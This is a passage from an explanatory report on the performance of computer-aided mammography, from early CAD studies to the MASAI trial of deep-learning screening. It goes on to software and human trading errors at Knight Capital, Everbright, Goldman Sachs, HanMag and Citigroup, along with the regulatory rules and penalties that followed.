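CAD no longer produced extra false alarms, but it still showed no benefit. The small differences in sensitivity and specificity could easily be due to chance. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms, against 0.9 without it), a condition in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. Some of these cases never become dangerous, so finding more of them may or may not help patients. The detection rate for invasive cancers, which can spread, was about the same with and without CAD.

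Radiologists differ in skill, and if weaker readers tended to work at clinics with CAD, the software would look worse than it was. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. These radiologists missed about 17% of cancers with the software (a sensitivity of 83.3%) and about 10% without it (89.6%).

This is the most alarming result in either study, but it is uncertain. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, those would include about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed perhaps two dozen. A few more misses would probably have made the difference statistically insignificant. Many of these radiologists also worked with CAD at one site and without it at another, so differences between the sites could have contributed. Lehman and colleagues advised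 caution about the finding.

### Why the marks did not help

The simplest explanation is that CAD put roughly two to four false marks on each mammogram. Under what Lehman and colleagues call the most optimistic view, the software would lead to one extra cancer diagnosis per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to get it. Radiologists who take the marks seriously will recall more healthy women, as happened at Fenton's seven facilities.

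Radiologists who get used to dismissing CAD marks are likely to dismiss some correct ones. This is the same problem as alert fatigue on a hospital ward, and it would explain why CAD made so little difference in the later data. A large laboratory study of digital mammograms, which Lehman and colleagues cite, found that the marks had no overall influence on the radiologists' decisions.

Neither explanation accounts for a fall in sensitivity. For that, radiologists would have to treat unmarked areas as cleared by the software. An earlier experiment by Stephen Taplin, Lehman and a colleague supports this idea. When the software failed to mark a visible lesion that contained no calcium, radiologists were significantly less likely to call it abnormal. CAD was also much better at finding calcium than masses, so the absence of a mark was a less reliable sign that an area contained no mass. In the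 120-case test, it marked both of the calcium clusters that reviewers could see at the cancer sites but only 16 of the 41 masses and other opacities.

Over-reliance of this kind is hard to confirm from clinic records. The approved procedure required radiologists to complete a full reading before seeing the software's marks, but a registry cannot show how carefully they did so. The experiment makes over-reliance a plausible cause of missed cancers, but no one has proved that it caused the ones in Lehman's data.

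### Objections to the two studies

Fenton's 2007 study drew criticism because it covered CAD's first years, when radiologists were still learning to use it and mostly read film. The results looked less harmful in a follow-up by Fenton's group, which covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centers. At the 25 centers that used CAD, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. The large rise in false alarms in the 2007 study is therefore not a reliable guide to CAD in general.

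The objection that the software was old is weaker. In January 1999 the FDA approved an improved version of R2's software that made far fewer stray marks, so most of Fenton's data probably came from after that change. Diagnostic Imaging reported that a later version placed 20% fewer marks than its predecessor, but a radiologist would still see well over a thousand false marks for each extra cancer found. Lehman's study used digital images throughout, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change its results.

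Both studies were observational, and this objection is harder to answer. Nobody assigned women to CAD at random, so clinics may have used it more on difficult mammograms. In Lehman's study, 83% of the mammograms with CAD came from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those without. The researchers adjusted for this difference, age, and the time since the last mammogram, but could not adjust for factors the registries had not recorded.

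CAD had its best result in a randomised British trial of 31,057 women, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). One radiologist with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, while two radiologists without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women. This suggests that CAD could replace the second reader in a country that uses two. It does not show that CAD helps a radiologist who would otherwise read alone, as was usual in America, because the trial had no group with one reader and no software.

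Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008) that the technology would become increasingly important if designers dealt with its weaknesses. But according to the medical news site MDedge, Fenton wrote in a commentary on Lehman's study that Congress should end Medicare coverage of CAD, and that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they worked in practice.

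### Deep-learning tools and the MASAI trial

The conclusions about CAD do not apply to the mammography software now on sale. ImageChecker contained neural networks, but current tools use much larger ones with many layers (deep learning), trained on huge collections of mammograms. They can also give the whole examination a risk score, which a clinic can use to decide how many radiologists should read it.

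The strongest evidence for these tools comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and had 44% less reading to do.

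Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the trial's final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. They were the trial's main outcome because a tool that gives most women one reader instead of two could lead to more of them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the method passed. Lund University, which ran the trial, emphasised the 12% drop (82 cases against 93) in its announcement, *AI support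 in breast cancer screening*, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity is more certain, though it comes mostly from the extra cancers that radiologists found at screening. Some of those cancers might never have made the woman ill, and finding them would raise sensitivity without helping her. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which makes a benefit more likely. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die. MASAI's sensitivity figures are lower than Lehman's partly because MASAI followed women for two years instead of one, which left more time for missed cancers to be discovered.

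Outside experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that MASAI had not recorded race or ethnicity and that its results might not apply to other software or to less experienced radiologists. Like the British trial of 2008, MASAI compared AI with a second radiologist, so its results do not show how much the software would help an American radiologist working alone. A larger British trial is now testing whether most mammograms need only one specialist if AI assists. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women to take part over three years.

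## Knight Capital's 45 minutes, August 2012

Knight Capital was a Jersey City broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions. Knight lost more than $460 million, and five days later it effectively handed control of the company to a group of rescuers. Unlike the algorithm in the 2010 flash crash, which did roughly what its user asked, Knight's router did something nobody at the firm intended. Knight was also the first firm the SEC punished under the Market Access Rule.

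Most of the public detail comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### How old code stayed in the router

Knight's router, SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange program to offer small investors better prices. The SEC approved the program on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August.

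Knight's programmers wrote new code for these orders to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted from its servers. Unused code like this, called dead code, does no harm unless something runs it, but Power Peg still worked well enough to send orders.

Power Peg had once relied on a counter that added up the shares as child orders filled and stopped the code when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move, so nobody discovered that it would now keep sending orders indefinitely.

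The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had been used to start Power Peg. On a server with the new code, "yes" sent the order to the Retail Liquidity Program, but on a server with the old code it still started Power Peg. A new flag would probably have prevented the accident, because the old code would not have responded to it.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time over successive days. Installing in stages is normally a precaution, because a fault can show up on a few machines before it reaches the rest. But a technician did not copy the code to the eighth server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

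### One order on the eighth server

Suppose a customer's order to buy 300 shares reaches the eighth server with the flag set to "yes". Power Peg sends a child order for 100 shares, which fills, and then sends another. The table compares how the code would have behaved before 2005 with how it behaved in 2012.

| Child orders filled | Shares bought | With a working counter | On the eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
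| 1 | 100 | 200 left, sends another | sends another |
| 2 | 200 | 100 left, sends another | sends another |
| 3 | 300 | none left, stops | sends another |
| 4 | 400 | – | sends another |
| 18,900 | 1,890,000 | – | sends another |

After the third child order, the customer had all 300 shares. Another part of Knight's system recognized that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. Everything the router bought from then on belonged to Knight. If the customer had been selling, the router would have kept selling shares that Knight did not own, leaving the firm short.

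The last row is close to what happened on average. The faulty code processed 212 parent orders, all small ones from retail customers, and these led to more than 4 million executions of about 100 shares each. Size limits on single orders would have let nearly all of these through, so the router needed to compare what it was sending with what the customer had asked for:

shares already filled + shares in open child orders ≤ shares in the parent order

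In the example, the fourth child order would raise the left side to 400, above the 300 on the right, so the router would block it. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking such a control.

### What the 45 minutes cost

| | |
|---|---|
| Parent orders | 212 |
| Executions | over 4 million |
| Shares traded | over 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Net long position | about $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Net short position | about $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
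| Loss | over $460 million |

The router made about 1,500 trades a second. Some accounts, including the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, give 4 million as the number of orders, but according to the SEC's order, that is the number of executions. The number of orders was probably higher, since some child orders normally go unfilled.

Knight's long and short positions were nearly equal, so a general rise or fall in the market would not have hurt it much. It lost money because its own trading had moved the prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the volume and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. If the router's buying pushes a share steadily from $20 to $22, Knight pays about $21 on average. If the price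 is back at $20 by the time Knight sells, it loses $1 a share, or nearly 5%. Knight's actual loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in combined positions.

Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight's loss was about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), a New York Times report, opened with a similar rate. Part of the loss, however, depended on the prices Knight got when it later closed out its positions.

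The $440 million in his headline came from Knight, which announced the day after the failure that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million" (Mondo Visione, *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing*, 2012). Many early accounts repeated the number. In its third-quarter results that October, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported trading losses of $457.6 million and professional fees of $3.5 million, for a total of $461.1 million. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" is close to that total, although its order describes the whole amount as a loss on the positions.

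Knight also claimed in its August statement that the errors had not harmed its clients. That may be true, but the SEC found that some other people trading the same shares got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. The SEC did not estimate the amounts.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when some customers' orders for pre-market trading triggered automatic e-mails from an internal system. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not set the messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

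The 97 e-mails referred to Power Peg, a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier and thought it had just deleted. Anyone who knew what Power Peg was would have had good reason to check the servers. It is easier to see in hindsight that the e-mails mattered, because a busy trading firm produces a lot of automatic mail. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

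Once trading began, the unwanted shares accumulated in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's total position. At that morning's average rate, the router would have passed the limit in under a second. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders, so the orders continued. Because the account normally held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

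At the opening, senior staff saw the 33 Account growing in PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool, which showed positions after trades had taken place. PMON raised no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so staff had to remember the account's $2 million limit to know that the account had exceeded it. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

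Knight had one control on price. It stopped the router from buying at more than 9.5% above the best offer, or selling at more than 9.5% below the best bid, in the market when the parent order arrived. If the best offer was $20, the router could pay up to $21.90. The control did not cover orders that Knight received before the opening and intended for the opening auction, as all 212 parent orders were. Even if it had, it would not have prevented unwanted trades at ordinary prices.

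Knight had no procedure for shutting SMARS down when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team therefore tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading, and Knight lost an average of about $50 million every five minutes.

In one attempted repair, the team made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This brought Power Peg back into use on all seven. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so they now set off the same runaway trading on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible first response, and it would have worked if the new code had been at fault. The SEC's order gives no time for this step, so the loss cannot be divided between the original mistake and the repair.

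Knight had already had a similar, smaller accident. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to rehearse disaster recovery. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate automatic price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. These repairs were reasonable for that one system, but Knight did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Doing so might have drawn attention to SMARS nine months before it failed.

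### How Knight broke the Market Access Rule

The Market Access Rule requires a broker to block bad orders automatically, write down its controls, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. The SEC found faults at Knight in all of these areas.

| Part of Rule 15c3-5 | What it requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | A documented system of controls for the risks of market access | No adequate safeguards for new code or dead code, no incident procedures, an incomplete written description |
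| (c)(1)(i) | Controls that block orders past preset credit or capital thresholds | No firm-wide threshold that could stop orders |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | No adequate check at the point where orders left SMARS |
| (e)(1) | A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction |
| (e)(2) | Yearly certification by the chief executive | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied |

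The two breaches of part (c) mattered most on the day, because either of the required controls could have stopped the trading sooner. The fault in the certificate was a drafting error and had little to do with the loss. The chief executive, Thomas Joyce, believed he was certifying that the controls complied.

Before the rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that it already complied. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, which is a good way to find broken controls but cannot find missing ones. Their written description of the controls left out whole trading desks. Knight did not add the desk responsible for the October 2011 loss until July 2012, and later reviewers spent much of their time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything.

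The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short selling. A broker must label short sales as such and must first have reason to believe that it can borrow the shares. Knight's router had labeled its short sales as ordinary sales, and nobody had arranged to borrow the shares.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6% of what it had lost, and to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, controlled its order routers, and responded to incidents. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Exchanges had used the rule earlier. WilmerHale notes that Nasdaq settled a case in December 2011 against the broker Jefferies, which later led Knight's rescue.

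Because the SEC had not yet issued formal guidance on the Market Access Rule, brokers read the Knight order closely to learn what the rule covered. WilmerHale pointed out that the order's findings about retesting old code and having a second person check an installation resembled Regulation SCI, a set of technology standards that the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted. That proposal would not have applied to most brokers, but the order suggested that the Market Access Rule already required some of the same practices of any broker with direct access to an exchange.

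### Why most of the trades stood

Knight's loss would have been much smaller if the exchanges had cancelled the trades. After the flash crash, investors complained that nobody could have predicted which trades the exchanges would cancel. The SEC therefore approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades in September 2010, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010).

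Under these rules, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from a reference price, usually the last sale, if an event affected between five and 19 stocks, and trades at least 30% away if it affected 20 or more. Knight's router had traded 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied. If the same fault had affected only ten stocks, the exchanges would have cancelled a larger share of the trades. A commenter on the proposal had warned that a trader might deliberately involve an extra stock to reach the higher threshold.

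Exchanges could depart from the thresholds if their own systems malfunctioned, but not if a broker's software did.

The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 symbols, according to The TRADE, and cancelled trades in six small stocks. NPR reports that the exchange compared prices with the opening price for trades made between 9:30 and 10:15. For a share that opened at $10, it would have cancelled sales at $13 or more and at $7 or less, and Knight would have had to keep any trades at prices in between.

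Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the decision that autumn, saying there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes across the market, according to Financial Planning. There is also a practical argument against cancelling trades. A firm that sold shares to Knight at 9:40 might have bought the same number elsewhere at 9:41 to balance its position, and cancelling only the first trade would have left it holding shares it did not want. Several firms had raised this problem in 2010 and proposed adjusting the prices of erroneous trades instead of cancelling them.

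In an earlier statement, which the law firm CMS (2012) republished, Schapiro also credited the new halts in individual shares with limiting the effects of Knight's trading. The halts were unlikely to save Knight itself, because most of the stocks it was trading appear to have moved by less than the 10% needed to trigger one.

### The rescue and the merger

Investors doubted that Knight would survive. Its shares fell 32% on the day of the failure and another 63% the next day, when they closed at $2.58. Knight depended on retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade to send it their customers' orders, and the brokers could easily have sent those orders elsewhere.

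On 6 August, Knight raised $400 million from six firms, which the Associated Press's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) lists as Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade. The firms received preferred shares that they could convert at $1.50 each into about 267 million new ordinary shares, or 73% of the company. That was well below the market price, and accounting rules required Knight to record the discount as a $373.4 million dividend to the firms. Existing shareholders therefore bore a large cost on top of the trading loss.

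Knight was also a designated market maker at the New York Stock Exchange, responsible for keeping trading orderly in particular securities. While the rescue was under way, the exchange temporarily gave Getco this duty for 680 of those securities, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Reallocates Knight's DMM to Getco*.

Customers came back fairly quickly. Without the August loss and a $143 million write-down, Knight would have made a small profit in the third quarter. The company asked IBM to review its processes and reorganized its risk management, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. Getco, another computerized trading firm, bought Knight in a $1.4 billion deal, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The two merged as KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013, three months before the SEC announced the penalty.

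Other brokers worried that the same thing could happen to them. At an SEC meeting on market technology that autumn, firms suggested that exchanges run their own kill switches, so that an exchange could cut off a broker whose staff were still looking for the fault, as Knight's staff had been.

### Whether one technician was to blame

Several mistakes led to Knight's $460 million loss, and avoiding any one of them would probably have prevented it. Knight left Power Peg on its servers for nine years, broke the counter without testing it, and reused the flag. A technician then forgot to copy a file to the eighth server, which left Power Peg in place there on 1 August. People often attribute the loss to the technician's mistake alone.

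The finance professor Jayanth Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considers the technician's mistake perhaps the least serious of three. He thinks the worst was the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005, because a firm should test any code that it leaves in a live system. There is a good case for this ranking, since with a working counter the eighth server would have used the wrong method for 212 small orders and then stopped. Copying mistakes are also much easier to predict than the chain of events that followed, because any firm that installs software by hand on eight machines, week after week, should expect someone to miss one eventually. The SEC thought that a "simple double-check" could have caught the mistake.

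Varma is less convinced by the rest of the SEC's case. The failures of 2003 and 2005 happened before the Market Access Rule existed, and he suspects that the SEC, embarrassed to fine a firm $12 million over one uncopied file, padded its order with unfounded complaints. He particularly objects to the idea that SMARS needed its own checks, because Knight already checked orders before they reached the router. Programmers do not normally make every routine repeat the previous one's checks, just as a website does not ask for a password at every step.

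The comparison with passwords is inexact because Knight's earlier checks examined the customers' orders, which had nothing wrong with them. The error arose inside SMARS, the last step before the market, so no earlier check could have caught it. Varma is right that a regulator enforcing a rule about controls will tend to find missing controls, but a limit on the firm's total position would have worked whatever the cause of the fault. Knight had the means to build one, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies from trading when losses passed a set amount.

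If Knight had set a firm-wide limit of $100 million on unmatched positions, a hypothetical figure 50 times the limit on the 33 Account, the router would have reached it in about 41 seconds at that morning's average rate. If Knight had then lost the same 7% closing out those positions, the technician's mistake would have cost it about $7 million, slightly less than the test data had cost it the previous October.

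## Order errors and weak limits after Knight, 2013 to 2022

Within a year and a half of Knight's failure, three more brokers sent out thousands of unintended orders. Their automatic limits were missing, too wide or switched off, much as at Knight, and one of the firms went bankrupt. Regulators in several countries then wrote new rules for automated trading. In May 2022, more than four years after the main European rules took effect, a trader at Citigroup in London typed a number into the wrong box and created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

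### Everbright, Goldman Sachs and HanMag

| | Everbright Securities (China) | Goldman Sachs (US) | HanMag Securities (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 August 2013 | 20 August 2013 | 12 December 2013 |
| Fault | Program errors and a failed buying limit | Internal orders went out as live ones at $1 | Division by 0 instead of 365 |
| Detection | By the exchange, in about a minute | By Goldman, before the market opened | By HanMag, right after 143 seconds of trading |
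| Firm's loss | About 73 million yuan for each 1% the shares fell | $38 million | 46.2 billion won ($40.6 million) |
| Trades cancelled? | No | Many cancelled or repriced | No, but some counterparties repaid |

The fault at Everbright, one of China's largest brokers, was in a program that traded with the firm's own money. The program placed 23.4 billion yuan of buy orders, of which 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) went through, according to a China Securities Regulatory Commission spokesperson quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. No single order was larger than 996,900 shares. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* confirms that every order complied with the exchange's rules on price and size, so its checks accepted them all. Between 11:05 and 11:07 a.m., the Shanghai Composite Index rose to 5.96% above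 its previous close.

Exchange staff identified Everbright as the buyer almost immediately and telephoned the firm at 11:07. The managers they reached were either out of the office or did not know what had happened. Everbright did not tell the public until 2:19 p.m. By then, rumors of good news had drawn in other buyers and the index had given up nearly all its gain. That day Everbright also sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds and bet on a fall in the index by selling 7,130 futures contracts.

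A firm that has bought too many shares by accident would normally try to reduce its risk in this way, but the commission punished Everbright for insider trading because it knew why prices had jumped and the public did not. The commission confiscated gains of 87.21 million yuan and fined the firm five times that amount, a total of 523 million yuan, according to China Daily's *Everbright Securities faces fines for erroneous trading* (2013). CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reported that the commission also barred four executives from the industry for life.

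Goldman's failure came four days later. Its software matched customers' options orders with the bank's own offers to trade, which were supposed to stay inside the system until a customer's order fitted one. A configuration error turned these offers into live orders, all priced at $1. According to the SEC (2015), Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening.

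Goldman's price check for orders sent before the opening was much looser than the one it used during the day, so thousands of $1 orders passed. It also had automatic blocks that cut off outgoing orders when the message rate rose too high. The blocks worked, but staff kept lifting them before the opening and for two minutes after it, according to *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a post on the legal blog SEC Actions. The employees responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the firm's policy on them. Goldman noticed the error before trading began and started cancelling orders, but did not finish in time. It paid a $7 million penalty under the Market Access Rule, which Knight had also broken.

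HanMag was a small broker with about 20 billion won of capital. Its staff entered settings such as interest rates each morning, and its software then automatically traded options on South Korea's KOSPI 200 share index. On 12 December 2013, an employee entered "remaining days/0" instead of "remaining days/365" in the interest-rate calculation, according to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. The software had no limit on how much it would pay or how little it would accept. It offered to sell one option at 0.51 points or buy it at 62.65, when HanMag could have sold it at 32.5 or bought it at 34.55.

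HanMag lost more than twice its capital in 143 seconds, as NYIF's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* notes. The firm counted 36,100 mistaken orders, according to a Financial Times report that Euro2day carried. A check that compared each order's price with the last trade would have stopped the worst of them, regardless of what the employee had typed.

### Who pays for a mistaken trade

Suppose a broker's faulty software sells options worth $10,000 for $1,000. If the trade stands, the broker loses $9,000 to the buyer. If the exchange cancels the trade, both return to where they started, unless the buyer has already resold the options and must replace them. The exchange can also change the price to, say, $9,000, which leaves the broker with a loss of $1,000.

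The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that Goldman could have lost $500 million if no trades had been cancelled or repriced. That is about $333 per contract, compared with the roughly $25 it actually lost. The difference, $462 million in total, would have gone to the firms on the other side of the trades. The options exchanges had rules for "clearly erroneous" trades, and a $1 price is easy to recognize as an error when the option is worth far more.

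The Shanghai Stock Exchange let Everbright's trades stand. Chinese law barred anyone from changing the result of a trade made under the rules, and cancelling would have hurt investors who had sold at the higher prices. The exchange also argued that a mistaken quantity is much harder to recognize than a mistaken price. It pointed out that Everbright's 7 billion yuan of purchases would have looked much the same as 100,000 customers each buying 70,000 yuan of shares.

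This distinction explains only some of the outcomes. The exchange's list of past errors includes one from 2005, when a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The trades stood even though the price was obviously wrong. The outcome depended more on whether the exchange had written a cancellation rule beforehand, as the American exchanges had.

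The decision in Shanghai also harmed ordinary investors. Those who bought during the surge could not sell those shares until the next trading day, while anyone with access to futures could hedge immediately. Everbright did so, selling most of its 7,130 contracts before telling the public anything.

South Korea's exchange could correct a derivatives trade only if both sides agreed, according to the *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014) from the FSC, the country's financial regulator. Most of HanMag's counterparties returned their gains, but a hedge fund, Casia Capital, kept about 36 billion won. HanMag could not pay, so the exchange's clearing house, which guarantees payment to the winning side of each trade, settled the trades from a fund to which all its members contribute. Other brokers lost part of their contributions while the exchange paid nothing, according to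 the Risk.net article *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*.

HanMag went bankrupt, and the Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation, its trustee, sued Casia for 10 billion won of the gains. Korean law lets people cancel a contract over their own grossly negligent mistake only if the other side knew of it and exploited it. The trustee pointed out that Casia had placed about 100 orders at prices where no sensible trader would expect a deal, and called them "predatory". Casia replied that the orders were part of a strategy for sudden price swings.

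In April 2023, after more than nine years of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled for Casia. The lower courts had found that Casia placed many of the orders before the market opened and traded the same way before and after the day of HanMag's mistake. This is good evidence that Casia was not reacting to the mistake, although this kind of strategy earns the most when another firm's software fails. In a related case, the court ordered HanMag's estate to repay the exchange 41.1 billion won. Bankruptcy limits how much such an order can recover, so the other brokers had reason to want a way to stop mistaken trades before settlement.

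South Korea changed its rules before the lawsuits ended. From September 2014, the exchange could correct or reject futures and options orders priced more than 1% to 5% away from the last trade, depending on the product. The Korea Times (2015) reported that the exchange planned a similar scheme for shares.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's error on 2 May 2022 began with a person rather than software. Two British regulators investigated it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute.

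On a public holiday in Britain, when most European exchanges were open, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. A client had asked the bank to sell futures on a world share index, and the sale would offset part of the resulting risk. The spreadsheet tool for building the list of shares was not working, so the trader entered the trade directly into the desk's order system. The system accepted either a value in dollars or a quantity of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

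A second fault kept the trader from noticing the first. The trader checked the order's size in a field that multiplies the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see that number for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were about hard blocks, which traders cannot override, and the rest were about soft blocks, which they can. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

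The warning most likely to have exposed the mistake was a soft block that applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. It appeared at the bottom of the list. Because the price feed was down, it did not give the value of the whole basket (the bank's "wave notional") and instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". A second pop-up then showed the correct total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

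The orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's system of execution algorithms. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day according to the usual pattern of trading volume. The FCA's figures show where the $444 billion went:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
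| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% in the first five minutes. Sales of that size on a quiet morning were very probably the main cause of the fall, though both regulators wrote only that the sales "coincided" with it.

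At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen for another reason, expecting the desk to be long by $1.075 billion. The screen showed that it was short by $800 million, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of the value of the shares it had sold.

The $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold was less than half of one percent of the basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Much of the reason it wasn't more was the algorithm's slow pace, not the limits. If the trader had chosen a method that sold everything at once, far more would probably have gone through before anyone noticed.

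### Missing blocks and unread alerts

Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket in London. Its New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. London's nearest equivalent was a hard block of $2 billion on each stock, which stopped only the largest orders. Another hard block rejected any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that it would also have stopped the whole order if it had applied.

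Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, and did not review it again until after the error. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

CitiSmart also sent staff 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader's order. The covering desk usually monitored customers' orders and did not pass the alerts on. While prices fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation.

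A third team was supposed to watch for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. Citigroup's alerts arrived in a proper monitoring system, but they were no more effective than the 97 e-mails Knight's staff ignored before the market opened in 2012.

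### Earlier incidents and the fines

The PRA considered the failure more serious because Citigroup had received so many warnings. In May 2018, Citigroup staff sent an exchange only one side of a two-sided trade and bought 2 million shares with no price limit. The error cost $2.7 million. In May 2021, a fault made Citigroup's software generate 1,066,493 child orders in one share, at about 600 a second. An outside exchange noticed before Citigroup did. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a bug had also switched off the separate control against duplicate orders.

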